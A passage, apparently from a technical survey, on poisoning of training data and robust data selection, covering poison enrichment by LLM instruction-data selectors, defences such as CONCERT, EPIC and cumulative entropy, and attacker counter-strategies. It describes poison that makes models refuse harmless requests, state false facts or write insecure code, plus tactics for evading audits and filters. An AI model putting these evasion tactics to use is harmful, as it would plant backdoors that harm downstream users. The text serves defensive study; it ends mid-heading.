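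Let ρ be the largest share of its coverage that any subset loses to the penalty. If ρ is below 1, a subset always keeps at least a share m = 1 − ρ of its value when records are added, a property called weak monotonicity. In the six-record pool with λ = 1, the subset of the three a records loses the largest share. Its coverage is 3 and its penalty is 1, so ρ = 1/3 and m = 2/3. With λ = 3, the penalty equals that subset's coverage, so ρ = 1. When λ is at most 1, the penalty is at most a share λ(n − 1)/n of the coverage, so ρ stays below 1 however the attacker changes the similarities.

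The attacker may change any entry in the table of similarities, provided that every similarity stays between 0 and 1 and the changes respect a limit. Lian and colleagues consider limits on the total change, on the square root of the sum of squared changes, and on the largest single change. The owner may not know which limit applies, so the defence prepares for a mixture of these attacks. Like SATURATE, it tries to raise the worst of several scores. It gives each record a weight between 0 and 1, the probability of choosing it, with the weights adding up to at most k. Let F(x, vⱼ) be the expected score with weights x after changes vⱼ of type j. The defence looks for the weights x that maximise

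min { Σ wⱼF(x, vⱼ) + (μ/2) Σ ‖vⱼ‖² + (θ/2) Σ (wⱼ − 1/J)² }

The minimum is over all permitted changes vⱼ and over shares wⱼ that add up to 1 across the J types of attack. The term with μ discourages large changes, and the term with θ keeps the minimum from depending on a single type of attack.

The algorithm starts with all record weights at 0 and repeats three steps.

1. For each type of attack, search for the changes that do the most damage to the current weights.
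2. Find the most damaging mixture of these attacks.
3. Raise the weights of records that improve the score under that mixture, and leave the others unchanged.

At the end, the k records with the largest weights form the subset.

The theorem guarantees at least 0.632m times the best possible value of this minimum, minus an error that shrinks as the algorithm takes more steps. With m = 2/3, the multiplier is about 0.42. But the minimum includes the terms with μ and θ, which can make it higher than the true worst-case score. The guarantee also applies only to the weights, and value can be lost when the owner keeps only the top k records.

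A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes the score's gradient changes smoothly with the similarities, and the coverage term's gradient does not. When two candidates are equally similar to a third record, a tiny change in similarity determines which one counts as its nearest, and the gradient jumps. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover the score that motivated it.

### How the defence did in tests

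The main tests used ten collections of 50 items each, with k = 5. Lian and colleagues let the attack distort the similarities, ran the selection, and then measured its value with the true similarities. One set of collections was artificial, with five clusters of ten items and two almost equally good representatives in each cluster, and the other came from real data. In the body of the paper, they give the main source of the real data as CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, but elsewhere they label the same results as MovieLens, a film dataset.

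On the real data, the attack reduced the selection's value by only about 0.09% on average when the total change was limited to 2, and by about 0.14% when the same limit applied to the root of the summed squares. When that second limit rose to 5, random changes reduced the value by 0.37%, while the optimised attack reduced it by 0.14%. The optimised attack had therefore not found the worst case, so these losses understate the damage an adversary could do.

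The artificial clusters were much more vulnerable. When the attacker could change each similarity by up to 0.5, the selection lost 17.8% of its value and covered 82% of the clusters instead of all of them. A classifier that gave each item the label of its most similar selected item dropped from 100% accuracy to 82%. But 0.5 is a very large change here, because similarities were only 0.05 to 0.12 between clusters and mostly 0.44 to 0.56 within them. The attacker could therefore make items from different clusters look more alike than items from the same one.

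The defence restored the classifier's accuracy to 100%, as did a simpler robust method based on gradient descent. The defence's effect on the selection's value depended heavily on the settings. In the table, "gain under attack" is the value of the robust selection minus that of an ordinary one, both under attack, divided by the ordinary selection's value without an attack.

| Data | Limit on the attack | Value lost without an attack | Gain under attack |
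|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Each change at most 0.5; defence prepared for 0.02 | −0.9% | 8.3% |
| Artificial | Each change at most 0.5 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Artificial | Total change at most 2 | −0.3% | 0.0% |
| Artificial | Root of summed squares at most 2 | 23.5% | −43.8% |
| Real | Each change at most 0.1 | 2.1% | −2.2% |
| Real | Total change at most 2 | 0.05% | −0.1% |
| Real | Root of summed squares at most 2 | 0.05% | 0.1% |

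In the best result, the attack made changes 25 times as large as the defence was designed for, so the theorem did not apply. The gain fell to 1.9% in the second row, which lists only one limit, apparently used for both the attack and the defence. In the fourth row, the robust selection did far worse under attack than the ordinary one, and the simpler robust method, at −42.9%, did almost as badly.

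Lian and colleagues also varied θ, but for a related score that their theorem does not cover. Raising θ from 0.1 to 10 made the selection more stable. Under the limit on single changes, the attack altered the selection's value by 0.22% instead of 0.84%. However, the loss without an attack rose from 3.0% to 4.0%, and the gains under all three types of attack were slightly smaller. They recommend setting θ to 1 as a compromise.

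On the film data, a simple genre classifier trained on an ordinary selection reached 41.3% accuracy. Selections made under attack gave 41.8% and 43.1%, depending on the limit, while the robust selections gave only 38.2% and 38.7%. Accuracy depended strongly on which genres the five chosen films happened to represent, which the score does not measure.

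## When a selector prefers the poisoned records

Selection can increase the proportion of poisoned records even when every score is correct, if a hostile supplier submits the highest-scoring versions of its harmful records. Ren and colleagues measured this effect in instruction data, the pairs of requests and answers that developers use to fine-tune language models.

### Measuring the concentration

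Let S_p be the share of the poisoned records that the selector chooses, and S_c the share of the clean ones. A pool of n records with poison rate p has pn poisoned records and (1 − p)n clean ones, so the selector chooses pnS_p of the former and (1 − p)nS_c of the latter. Together these fill the budget:

k/n = pS_p + (1 − p)S_c

Poison makes up pS_p / (k/n) of the chosen subset. Enrichment, E, is this share divided by the poison rate p:

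E = S_p / (pS_p + (1 − p)S_c) = S_p / (k/n)

Selection concentrates the poison when E is above 1 and dilutes it when E is below 1. Suppose p = 0.10 and the selector chooses 60% of the poisoned records and 10% of the clean ones. It then keeps 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15 of the pool. Poisoned records make up 0.06/0.15 = 40% of the chosen subset, four times their share of the pool, so E = 4.

Because E equals S_p divided by the fraction kept, it can never exceed n/k. At a 15% budget the maximum is 6.67, which a selector reaches only by choosing every poisoned record. Enrichment figures at different budgets are therefore hard to compare. An enrichment of 6.07 at a 15% budget means the selector chose 91% of the poisoned records, while 7.04 at a 5% budget means it chose only 35%.

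### Which selectors preferred which poison

Ren and colleagues tested six selectors and three kinds of poison: refusals of harmless requests, false facts, and insecure code. Four of the selectors account for most of the results, and *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) describes what each one scores. AlpaGasus uses quality ratings from a language model, and DEITA uses two models trained to rate complexity and quality. LESS uses gradients to estimate how much a record would influence performance on examples of a target task. IFD (instruction-following difficulty) measures how much the request affects the difficulty of generating the answer.

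The table gives results at a 15% budget, with Qwen2.5-7B for refusals and false facts and Qwen3-32B for code. The share of poison chosen follows from E.

| Poison | Selector | E | Poisoned records chosen | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | IFD | 6.07 | 91% | Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 94% |
| Refusals | DEITA | 0.93 | 14% | Refusals rose from 0% to 1% |
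| False facts | DEITA | 3.64 | 55% | Truthfulness score fell by 0.072 |
| False facts | AlpaGasus | 0.20 | 3% | Truthfulness score fell by 0.003 |
| Insecure code | DEITA | 6.67 | 100% | Insecure answers rose from 0% to 57% |
| Insecure code | IFD | 0 | 0% | No model trained |

The truthfulness score is the share of correct answers on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions.

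No selector was safe against every kind of poison. DEITA slightly reduced the share of refusals but kept all 93 insecure-code records, which made up 6% of the 1,488-record pool and 42% of the 223 records it selected. IFD rejected all the insecure code but chose nearly all the refusals. LESS also raised the share of refusals, about fivefold, but cut the share of false facts to 0.09 times its level in the pool. An owner who tests a selector against one kind of poison therefore learns little about how it will treat another.

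Fitting the records to the selector raised IFD's enrichment for refusals from 1.21 to 6.07. *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) found that scores such as IFD often select a record for superficial features of its wording rather than its true quality, which may be one reason a harmful record can still score well.

A larger scoring model did not help. With IFD and a 5% budget, increasing the scoring model from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters raised enrichment for false facts from 2.84 to 7.04. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the attacks. General-knowledge scores changed by about one percentage point at most, and the models trained on insecure code wrote working programs about as often as before.

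*High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* reports a similar contrast with a different attack. Each pool held 100 poisoned records and 1,900 clean ones, and the selector kept the best 10%. It kept none of the openly harmful records, but it kept 91 or 92 of the 100 records fitted to the selector. That is an enrichment of at least 9.1 out of a possible 10, and poisoned records made up about 46% of the 200 kept.

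### Enrichment, numbers and harm

Enrichment alone does not show how much poison reaches training. Ren and colleagues varied the poison rate for false facts, again with IFD and a 5% budget. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Poison rate in the pool | E | Poisoned records chosen | Poison in the chosen subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.04 | 35% | 70% |
| 1% | 10.78 | 54% | 11% |
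| 0.5% | 12.81 | 64% | 6% |

As the poison became rarer, enrichment rose, because fewer poisoned records competed with one another for places in the subset. But both the number of poisoned records in the subset and their share of it fell. Souly and colleagues found that the number matters most for a backdoor, so an owner should count the poisoned records selected as well as measure their enrichment.

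False facts may work differently from trigger phrases. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 825 records that IFD chose from a pool of 5,500. The subset included 200 of the pool's 500 records with false facts, and the truthfulness score fell by an average of 0.062 over three runs. Training on the whole pool lowered it by only 0.034, which was not statistically significant. The 200 false records, at 24% of the training data, appeared to do more harm than all 500 did at 9%. Honest records may counteract a false fact but not a trigger phrase that never appears in them, though three runs per setting are too few to settle this.

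Ren and colleagues also tested whether IFD picks the more harmful poisoned records. They replaced the 200 poisoned records IFD had selected with 200 drawn at random from the same 500 and kept the honest records unchanged. In this single run, the truthfulness score fell by 0.055 in both cases. The result is no evidence that IFD's choices were more harmful than other poisoned records, and it suggests that selection does its damage by letting in a larger share of poison.

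Ren and colleagues also propose a warning statistic that can be computed without a training run. It is the share of known poisoned records that score above the cutoff for the top 15% of clean ones. Across six combinations of selector and poison, it was at least 0.596 in those where selection concentrated poison and at most 0.008 in the rest. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the statistic and the measured concentration come from the same scores on the same records. The owner also needs labelled examples of the poison, so the statistic can't be used to detect kinds that nobody has anticipated.

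Random selection would avoid the problem, since its enrichment is 1 on average, though it leaves the poison at its original rate. It can also sacrifice little performance. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose 326,000 records from a pool of 5.8 million. A model trained on IFD's choices averaged 35.7 across seven tests, compared with 44.5 for a plain random sample. In that setting, IFD would have exposed the owner to poisoning and produced a worse model. But the best selector they tested averaged 50.9, so random selection can also sacrifice considerable performance.

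### Testing for over-selected suppliers

CONCERT, the defence that Ren and colleagues propose, has two parts, and neither needs examples of poison. The first is an audit of suppliers. If a supplier's identity has nothing to do with which records the selector chooses, the number X chosen from a supplier with m records follows the hypergeometric distribution, as if someone had drawn k records from the pool blindfolded:

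P(X = x) = C(m, x) · C(n − m, k − x) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The audit sums these probabilities for all counts at least as high as the observed one, and flags the supplier if the total is very small. If one supplier had sent the 93 insecure records, a random selection would include about 14 of them on average, and the probability that it would include all 93 is around 10⁻⁸⁵.

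With many suppliers, some will have high counts by luck. The audit therefore uses Holm's correction, which keeps the chance of wrongly flagging even one supplier at or below 5%. In 1,000 simulations that randomly shuffled the records among suppliers, the audit flagged at least one supplier between 2.9% and 5.1% of the time.

The audit works well when all the poison comes from one supplier, but less well when the attacker spreads it across several. With six hostile suppliers, Holm's correction gave a detection rate of 28.5% for false facts and 17.25% for insecure code. A less strict correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged suppliers, raised these rates to about 48% and 34%.

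Poison can escape notice when it is spread across several suppliers. Suppose the 1,488 records come from 15 suppliers with about 99 records each, and six of them supply roughly equal shares of the 93 poisoned records. From each of the six, the selector chooses all of the roughly 15 poisoned records and about 8 of the 84 clean ones, at the rate for clean records in that pool. The total of 23 is higher than the 15 expected by chance, but a count that high has a probability of about 2%. With 15 suppliers, Holm's correction flags nobody unless at least one probability is below 0.33%, so it flags none of the six.

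The audit can also flag honest suppliers, because selectors choose disproportionately from some honest sources too. Ivison and colleagues found that IFD selected far more than a proportionate share of records from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots. ShareGPT made up 1.7% of their pool, so a random draw of 10,000 records would include about 172 from it. With 12 sources in the pool, 210 ShareGPT records would be enough to trigger a flag, though they would make up only 2.1% of the subset. In a larger subset, an even smaller preference would trigger one. Ren and colleagues accept that a supplier may be over-selected because its data are better, and treat a flag as a reason for review rather than proof of malice.

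### Requiring two selectors to agree

The second part of CONCERT chooses the subset again, using a second selector as a check on the first.

1. Rank every record in the pool with each selector, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).
2. As the partner for the selector already in use, take the candidate whose ranking has the lowest correlation with it.
3. Give each record the worse of its two ranks.
4. Keep the k records with the best results.

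A record in the top 1% for one selector but only the top 70% for the other gets a combined rank of 0.70. Tailoring a poisoned record to one selector therefore doesn't help it get selected unless the other selector also ranks it fairly high.

CONCERT lowered enrichment for insecure code from 6.67 to 0. In three training runs, the attacked models gave 56, 56 and 41 insecure answers out of 90, and the defended models gave none. For false facts, enrichment fell from 3.59 to 0.67 and the harm to truthfulness fell by 75%, though this rests on a single run. At an enrichment of 0.67, the subset still included about 50 of the 500 false records, down from about 270.

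For false facts, IFD would have been a poor partner for DEITA, because each concentrated the poison by a factor of about 3.6. The correlation rule instead picked AlpaGasus, which had rejected nearly all of the poison. For code, IFD was the only candidate, so that experiment did not test the rule. Taking the worse of the two ranks worked better than averaging them. Averaging let in 7 of the 93 insecure records, because a very good rank from one selector could make up for a poor one from the other.

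The owner could use only the partner selector, but this would lose many good records. Of the clean records that the original selector valued highly, CONCERT kept 96% in the false-fact pool and 90% in the code pool, while switching kept only 51% and 60%. If the two selectors' rankings had been unrelated, CONCERT would have kept only about 39%. The selectors must therefore have agreed on these clean records much more often than on the poison.

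CONCERT certifies that every chosen record is in the top share t of both rankings, whatever the attacker did, where t is the worst combined rank among the chosen records. The certificate does not limit how many poisoned records meet that standard, and the standard can be low. If the rankings are unrelated, a share t² of the pool is in the top share t of both, so filling a 15% budget requires t = √0.15, or about 0.39. A poisoned record would then need to reach only the top 39% of each ranking. Greater disagreement between the selectors makes it harder for a record to rank high in both, but it also lowers the rank a record needs in each.

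Ren and colleagues also tested a supplier who knows the rule and submits the versions of its records that do best under it. CONCERT still chose no insecure code. For false facts, enrichment under CONCERT rose from 0.44 to 0.56, in a pool where the original selector's enrichment was only 1.64. These tests reused records from an existing generator and did not cover an attacker who writes new records to suit both selectors, which is the more serious threat to the defence.

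### What carries over to submodular scores

The enrichment formula only counts records, so it applies to any selection method. The experimental results apply less directly to facility location, which Ren and colleagues did not test. Choosing the k records with the highest individual scores is the special case of submodular selection in which a set's value is the sum of its records' scores, so a record's marginal gain never changes and greedy selection returns exactly the top k. With diminishing returns, a record's chance of being selected also depends on what the algorithm has already chosen.

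For example, suppose a pool of 100 records has 15 groups of six identical honest records and ten poisoned records. All the poisoned records have higher quality scores than the honest ones. With k = 10, choosing by quality alone takes all ten, for an enrichment of 10. Under facility location, the result depends on how the poisoned records relate to one another:

- If all ten are identical, greedy selection takes one of them and then nine honest records. Enrichment is 1.
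- If each is unlike anything else, its gain is only 1, against 6 for an honest group, and greedy selection takes none of them.
- If the budget then rises to 25, greedy selection takes one record from each honest group. Further copies add nothing, so the ten poisoned records fill the remaining places. Poison makes up 40% of the subset, and enrichment is 4.

Diminishing returns therefore protect against repetitive poison, but a large budget can let in unusual poison once the honest groups are covered.

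Other ways of rewarding variety favour outliers from the start. Kaushal, Ramakrishnan and Iyer (2022), in *Submodlib*, distinguish scores for representation, such as facility location, from scores for diversity, which consider only the chosen records and prefer outliers. One diversity score, which is not submodular, is the smallest distance between any two chosen records. *Streaming algorithms for robust max-min diversification* (2026) describes it as particularly vulnerable to noisy records. If the ten unusual poisoned records were farther from everything else than the honest groups are from one another, they would be the best ten records by this score. A submodular score can also prefer outliers. Kaushal and colleagues list a submodular diversity score based on the determinant of a table of similarities.

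Coverage scores can have the same weakness. The k-center method minimizes the largest distance from any record to its nearest chosen one. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) notes that it often selects isolated outliers, a problem that facility location eases by averaging over all records. In image classification, *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) found that k-center selection is more likely to include poisoned examples.

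Many owners will want both quality and coverage. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, run greedy selection on a weighted sum, where a record's gain is

(1 − α) × (its gain in facility location) + α × (its quality score)

With α = 1 this is ordinary top-k selection, and with α = 0 it is facility location. The mixture raised the average reward score on each model's worst 10% of answers by 5.2% compared with selection by quality alone. These experiments had no adversary, but one could exploit the quality term because it has no diminishing returns.

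Suppose the ten poisoned records are identical and have a quality score of 9, while honest records have a score of 2. With α = 0.5, a second poisoned copy still adds 4.5 to the objective, while a new honest group adds 4, so greedy selection with k = 10 takes all ten poisoned records. With α = 0.25, the second copy adds 2.25 and a new honest group adds 5, so greedy selection takes only one poisoned record. In both cases, the mixture is monotone and submodular and greedy's guarantee holds.

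An owner can apply CONCERT's audit to a submodular selection without changes, but its false alarms become harder to interpret. Facility location is supposed to favour suppliers whose records represent many others, and coverage of medical conditions favours a specialist hospital with rare cases. The audit would flag both kinds of supplier, even though the owner wants the selection to favour them. With a cap on each source, the owner doesn't have to judge which flags are false alarms, but the cap limits honest and hostile suppliers alike.

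The agreement rule needs more adjustment because a record in a submodular selection has no fixed rank. The owner could remove every record that a second selector ranks below a threshold, then run greedy selection on the rest. Greedy selection would keep its approximation factor relative to the best subset of the remaining records. If the threshold also removed rare honest records, that subset could be worth much less than the best one in the original pool.

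## Selection as a defence while training neural networks

Most of the selectors described so far choose records once, before training. But a neural network trains in many passes over the data, called epochs, and between passes the owner can measure how each record affects the partly trained network. Poisoned records that look ordinary before training may stand out in these measurements. Researchers first used the measurements to speed up training, and later to exclude poisoned records.

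### Choosing records that reproduce the gradient

Training lowers the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are. Each step uses the sum of the records' gradients. If a small weighted subset has nearly the same gradient sum, training on it takes nearly the same path with less computation. *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models* (2019) introduced CRAIG, which uses facility location to find such a subset.

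Let gᵤ be the gradient of record u. CRAIG assigns every record in the pool to the chosen record with the nearest gradient. Each chosen record j gets a weight wⱼ, the number of records assigned to it, including itself. Replacing gᵤ with the gradient of u's representative causes an error equal to the distance between the two, so by the triangle inequality

‖Σ gᵤ − Σ wⱼgⱼ‖ ≤ Σ min { ‖gᵤ − gⱼ‖ : j ∈ S }

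The sums over u cover the whole pool, and the sum over j covers the chosen subset S. Let M be at least the greatest distance between any two gradients, and define the similarity of j and u as M − ‖gᵤ − gⱼ‖. Facility location with this similarity equals nM minus the right-hand side, so the subset with the highest score has the lowest bound on the gradient error. The score is monotone and submodular, so the greedy algorithm keeps its factor of 0.632.

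That factor applies to the score, though, and gives a much weaker guarantee on the error. If the best subset has an error bound of 0.1nM, its score is 0.9nM. The greedy algorithm is then guaranteed a score of only 0.57nM, which allows an error bound of 0.43nM, more than four times as large. In practice, training on CRAIG's subsets was up to six times faster on convex problems, where every local minimum of the loss is also a global one, and up to three times faster on non-convex problems, with almost no change in final loss or test error.

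Neural networks pose two further difficulties, according to *Towards Sustainable Learning* (2023). Their gradients have so many coordinates that comparing them in full is slow and gives poor core-sets, so later methods compare only the gradients at the last layer. The gradients also change during training, and it is unclear how often to select a new core-set.

CRAIG alone is no defence, because it approximates the gradient of the whole pool, including the poisoned records. If 100 poisoned records have the same gradient, CRAIG may choose only one of them, but it gives that one a weight of 100.

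### Deleting records that stand alone

The first defences built on this idea used the weights to look for poison. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) considers an attacker who wants the network to misclassify one particular image. The attacker slightly alters up to 1% of the training images and leaves their labels correct. The attack works only if the average gradient of the poisoned images resembles the gradient the target image would have with the wrong label.

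Only about 40 of a set of 500 poisoned images (8%) were responsible for the attack's success when the network trained from scratch. The attack still worked when only those images were used, and it failed when they were removed. The share was about 90% when only the last layer was retrained, because the attacker then had far fewer gradient coordinates to imitate.

These effective images also become isolated during training. Each starts as a different clean image, and its gradient moves towards the target's along its own path, so for a while that gradient resembles neither those of its own class nor those of the other poisoned images. The defence, EPIC, looks for such images in four steps.

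1. Train normally for 10 to 30 epochs.
2. In each class, run greedy facility location on the last-layer gradients until it has chosen 10% to 30% of the records.
3. Compute the weights as in CRAIG, and delete every chosen record with a weight of 1.
4. Train on everything that remains for a few epochs, then select again.

Selection is used here to find records to delete, and unselected records stay in the training set. Facility location covers large groups first, so it selects isolated records only if the budget is large enough. In the six-record pool, it selects c, the rare honest record, only when k = 3. The weights are then 3, 2 and 1, and EPIC deletes c.

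Yang and colleagues tested EPIC on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with a poison rate of 1%.

| Attack | What the owner trains | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Matching | Whole network from scratch | 45% to 1% | 95.0% to 90.3% |
| Sleeper Agent, a backdoor | Whole network from scratch | 79% to 12% | 94.4% to 88.3% |
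| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 86% to 1% | 94.7% to 94.8% |
| Feature Collision | Last layer only | 40% to 0% | 94.7% to 94.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole pretrained network | 80% to 0% | 92.2% to 92.4% |

The defence did not reduce accuracy when training started from a pretrained network, but it lowered accuracy by five or six percentage points when the network was trained from scratch. Choosing only 10% of the records in step 2 reduced this drop to about 2.5 points against Gradient Matching, with an attack success rate of 2.3%. Yang and colleagues write that EPIC needs nearly no extra time, but in that setting the time they measured rose from 78 minutes to 110. A rival defence, which trains the network on newly made poison, gave similar protection but took more than five times as long in shorter runs.

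Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the training loss after the deletions, but it does not guarantee that EPIC deletes the poison. They did not test an attack designed to evade EPIC. They argue that such an attacker would have to create clusters of effective images, which would take a great deal of computation and might weaken the attack.

An easier option for a supplier who can add records is to submit each effective image twice. The two copies have the same gradient, so whichever one the greedy algorithm chooses has a weight of at least 2, and EPIC keeps both. If 40 images carry the attack, 80 records could be enough. Removing exact duplicates beforehand would stop this, though the supplier could then try slightly different copies.

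*COLLIDER* (2022) uses gradients to defend against backdoors. It builds on an earlier method for false labels, which keeps the records with the most central gradients because false labels tend to produce unusual gradients. COLLIDER also uses local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how many directions the data spread in around a record. Facility location remains submodular if a selector subtracts such an estimate for each chosen record, but adding a record can then lower the score, so the greedy algorithm loses its guarantee.

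### Leaving out records that are learned too easily

A more recent defence selects records that the network is uncertain about, which tends to leave out the poisoned ones. In a typical backdoor attack, many records share one trigger and one label. The network learns this shortcut quickly, so it soon becomes very confident about the poisoned records while it is still uncertain about many honest ones.

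Zhao and Wressnegger measure uncertainty by entropy. If the network gives class i the probability qᵢ, the entropy is −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ. This is 0 when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes have the same probability. Entropy after a single epoch was unreliable, because the selected subset sometimes had little poison but often had a lot. They therefore rescale the entropies to run from 0 to 1 in each epoch and average them over 40 epochs to get the cumulative entropy.

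1. Train for ten epochs, and set the size of the subset to the number of records whose score is above the average for correctly classified records.
2. In each of the next 40 epochs, train on the whole pool, then partly "unlearn" the uncertain records by training on softened labels. This widens the gap between honest and poisoned records. Then update the scores.
3. Keep the records with the highest scores, and train a new network on them from scratch.

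This method scores each record separately, so its objective is submodular only in the trivial sense that a record's marginal gain never changes, and it does not discourage selecting near-copies. Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that they have no theory to explain why a subset with a high total score should be clean.

On CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 5%, eight backdoor attacks succeeded 95% to 100% of the time without a defence. With the defence, they succeeded 1.8% of the time on average and 5.7% at worst. Accuracy averaged 94.38%, compared with 94.41% without the defence. The procedure took 3% less time than ordinary training because the final training set was a little over half of the pool. At least one attack succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of five rival defences.

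In the worst case, poison still made up 0.54% of the selected subset, or about 150 of the original 2,500 poisoned images. By the measure used for language-model selectors, enrichment was about 0.11. On a text dataset, the attack succeeded 4.9% of the time when the trigger was a rare word and 12.7% of the time when it was a type of sentence structure.

### What attackers can do in response

Zhao and Wressnegger tested their defence against attackers who know how it works. The table shows each approach's highest success rate against the defence across the backdoors they tried, and the success rate of the same attack on an undefended network.

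| What the attacker does | Success against the defence | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons the records with the highest cumulative entropy | 11.7% | 100% |
| Refines that choice over several rounds | 3.2% | 91% |
| Divides the poison among four different triggers | 2.1% | 76% |
| Poisons a pool already reduced to its most informative half | 4.4% | 72% |
| Gives half of the poisoned records random labels | 30.0% | 71% |

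The last approach works because random labels make the poisoned records harder to learn. The random labels also weaken the backdoor, but an attacker who expects this defence might accept that. With the same type of trigger, only 1.2% of attacks got through without random labels, compared with 13.9% at worst when the attacker randomised 10% of the poisoned labels.

EPIC and cumulative entropy make opposite assumptions about poison. EPIC deletes records that resemble no others, while cumulative entropy leaves out records that are easy for the network to learn. An attacker who knows which method the owner uses can prepare the kind of poison that the other method is designed to remove. EPIC might also delete rare but honest records, such as a specialist hospital's unusual cases, whereas cumulative entropy would probably keep them because they are hard to learn.

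Poisoned records are therefore isolated only in some attacks, so no selector can rely on their isolation. Rarer poison isn't necessarily easier to remove, either. When Zhao and Wressnegger lowered the poison rate from 5% to 1%, the network learned the trigger more slowly, the gap in loss between honest and poisoned records was smaller in the first epochs, and slightly more poison could get through. The attack still succeeded less than 5% of the time.

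### Aiming for the centre of the honest data

Acharya, Sanghavi and colleagues (2025) try to avoid assumptions about how poison behaves. In *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data*, they use a pretrained network to represent each record as a vector, then look for a subset whose mean is close to the centre of the honest records. Kernel herding, an older method, selects a subset whose mean is close to that of the whole pool, which poison can move.

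Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted records that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean, one record is enough. Including 1,000 with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 raises their mean from 2.5 to 202, and a larger number would raise it further. One record's share of the pool approaches 0 as the pool grows, so the mean's breakdown point is 0.

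The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the records. In one dimension it is the ordinary median, which is 3 in the example however large the added number is. In more dimensions, each record in effect pulls the point towards itself with the same strength at any distance. At a point far from all the honest records, their pulls are in nearly the same direction, so a minority of poisoned records cannot balance them. The geometric median therefore has a breakdown point of 1/2, the highest possible.

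The selection algorithm first computes the geometric median μ and sets a search direction θ to μ. It then repeats two steps until it has selected k records.

1. Choose the record whose vector x has the largest inner product with θ.
2. Replace θ with θ + μ − x.

The second step makes records similar to x less likely to be chosen next, which spreads the selection out. The squared distance between the subset's mean and μ is not submodular, so the greedy algorithm's approximation factor of 0.632 does not apply. Acharya and colleagues prove that the subset's mean approaches μ at a rate of 1/k. Selecting four times as many records therefore reduces the error to about a quarter, whereas random sampling, whose error shrinks as 1/√k, would only halve it.

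However, μ is not the honest mean. Apart from a small error in computing μ, the theorem bounds the squared distance between them by

8σ² (1 − p)² / (1 − 2p)²

where σ² is the average squared distance of an honest record from the honest mean. With p = 20%, the bound is about 14σ². Even with no poison at all it is 8σ², although a single honest record picked at random has an expected squared distance of only σ². The bound shows that the damage is limited, but not that the subset represents the honest data well.

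The theorem also assumes that no vector is longer than R, so even the ordinary mean can move by at most 2pR, which is 0.02R at a poison rate of 1%. The advantage of the geometric median should therefore matter most when a large part of the pool is corrupt.

The experiments fit this expectation. The table gives the accuracy of a network trained on part of CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes of small images.

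| Corruption | Share of pool kept | Geometric median | Best other selector | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of labels false | 20% | 52.6% | 42.3% | 34.5% |
| 35% of labels false | 30% | 58.4% | 38.0% | 32.3% |
| 20% of images degraded | 20% | 47.1% | 44.4% | 41.0% |
| Images altered to fool a trained network | 20% | 45.4% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Images altered to fool a trained network | 30% | 51.8% | 51.7% | 52.9% |

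The method beat the alternatives by a wide margin when many labels were false. Its lead was small against adversarially altered images, and in one case random selection did better. None of these alterations was meant to plant a backdoor or change the answer for a chosen target, so the results are little evidence of how the method would handle either threat. A few poisoned records that resemble honest ones would hardly change the mean of the subset.

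Selection was also no better than training on all the data. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger image dataset, with 20% false labels, the network reached 41.9% accuracy with the best 80% of the pool and 44.4% with all of it. Acharya and colleagues' method was therefore a good way to reduce the computation needed to train on noisy data, but not to improve accuracy.

### When choosing clean records is worse than chance

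Many defences need a small set of clean records to start from, and so does measuring coverage on a trusted reference set. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) examined what happens if an owner has to pick that set from the poisoned pool. The set has to be almost perfectly clean. One poisoned record among 100 reduced the share of poison caught by one detector from 99.95% to 3%. With eight poisoned records among 1,000, attacks still succeeded 82% of the time after the use of a method for removing backdoors, compared with 13% when the set was clean.

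Five automated methods were then tested on choosing 1,000 clean images from CIFAR-10 under four kinds of attack. Every method did worse than random choice against at least one attack. In the most extreme case, one method chose only poisoned images, while a random choice from the attacked class was 90% clean. That method selected images close to a typical example of the class, but it had reconstructed the example from a network trained on the poisoned pool.

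Human inspection did not reliably find poisoned images either. Forty-eight experts from data-labelling companies each inspected 1,000 images, of which 10% were poisoned. They missed about 8% of the poisoned images that had only a false label, but more than 86% of those with a correct label and slightly altered pixels. Guessing at random would have missed about 90%. They also flagged 9% of the clean images as poisoned.

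Zeng and colleagues propose Meta-Sift as a remedy. If poison follows a different pattern from honest data, a network trained on clean data should make large errors on the poison. Meta-Sift therefore looks for the split of the pool in which training on one part gives the highest loss on the other.

Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each record a weight between 0 and 1 for membership in the clean part. A small auxiliary network computes the weight from the record's loss, and Meta-Sift alternates between adjusting this network and the main one. It repeats this with different random seeds, combines the weights and keeps the highest-weighted records in each class. Zeng and colleagues report that the chosen sets were 100% clean under a wide range of attacks, and that Meta-Sift was orders of magnitude faster than existing methods.

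The loss on the left-out part need not be submodular, so the greedy algorithm's guarantee does not apply here. The method also assumes that most records are clean and that poisoned records produce a high loss. It is unlikely to detect a poisoned record that a network trained on clean data would classify correctly with high confidence.

### Certifying predictions with separate subsets

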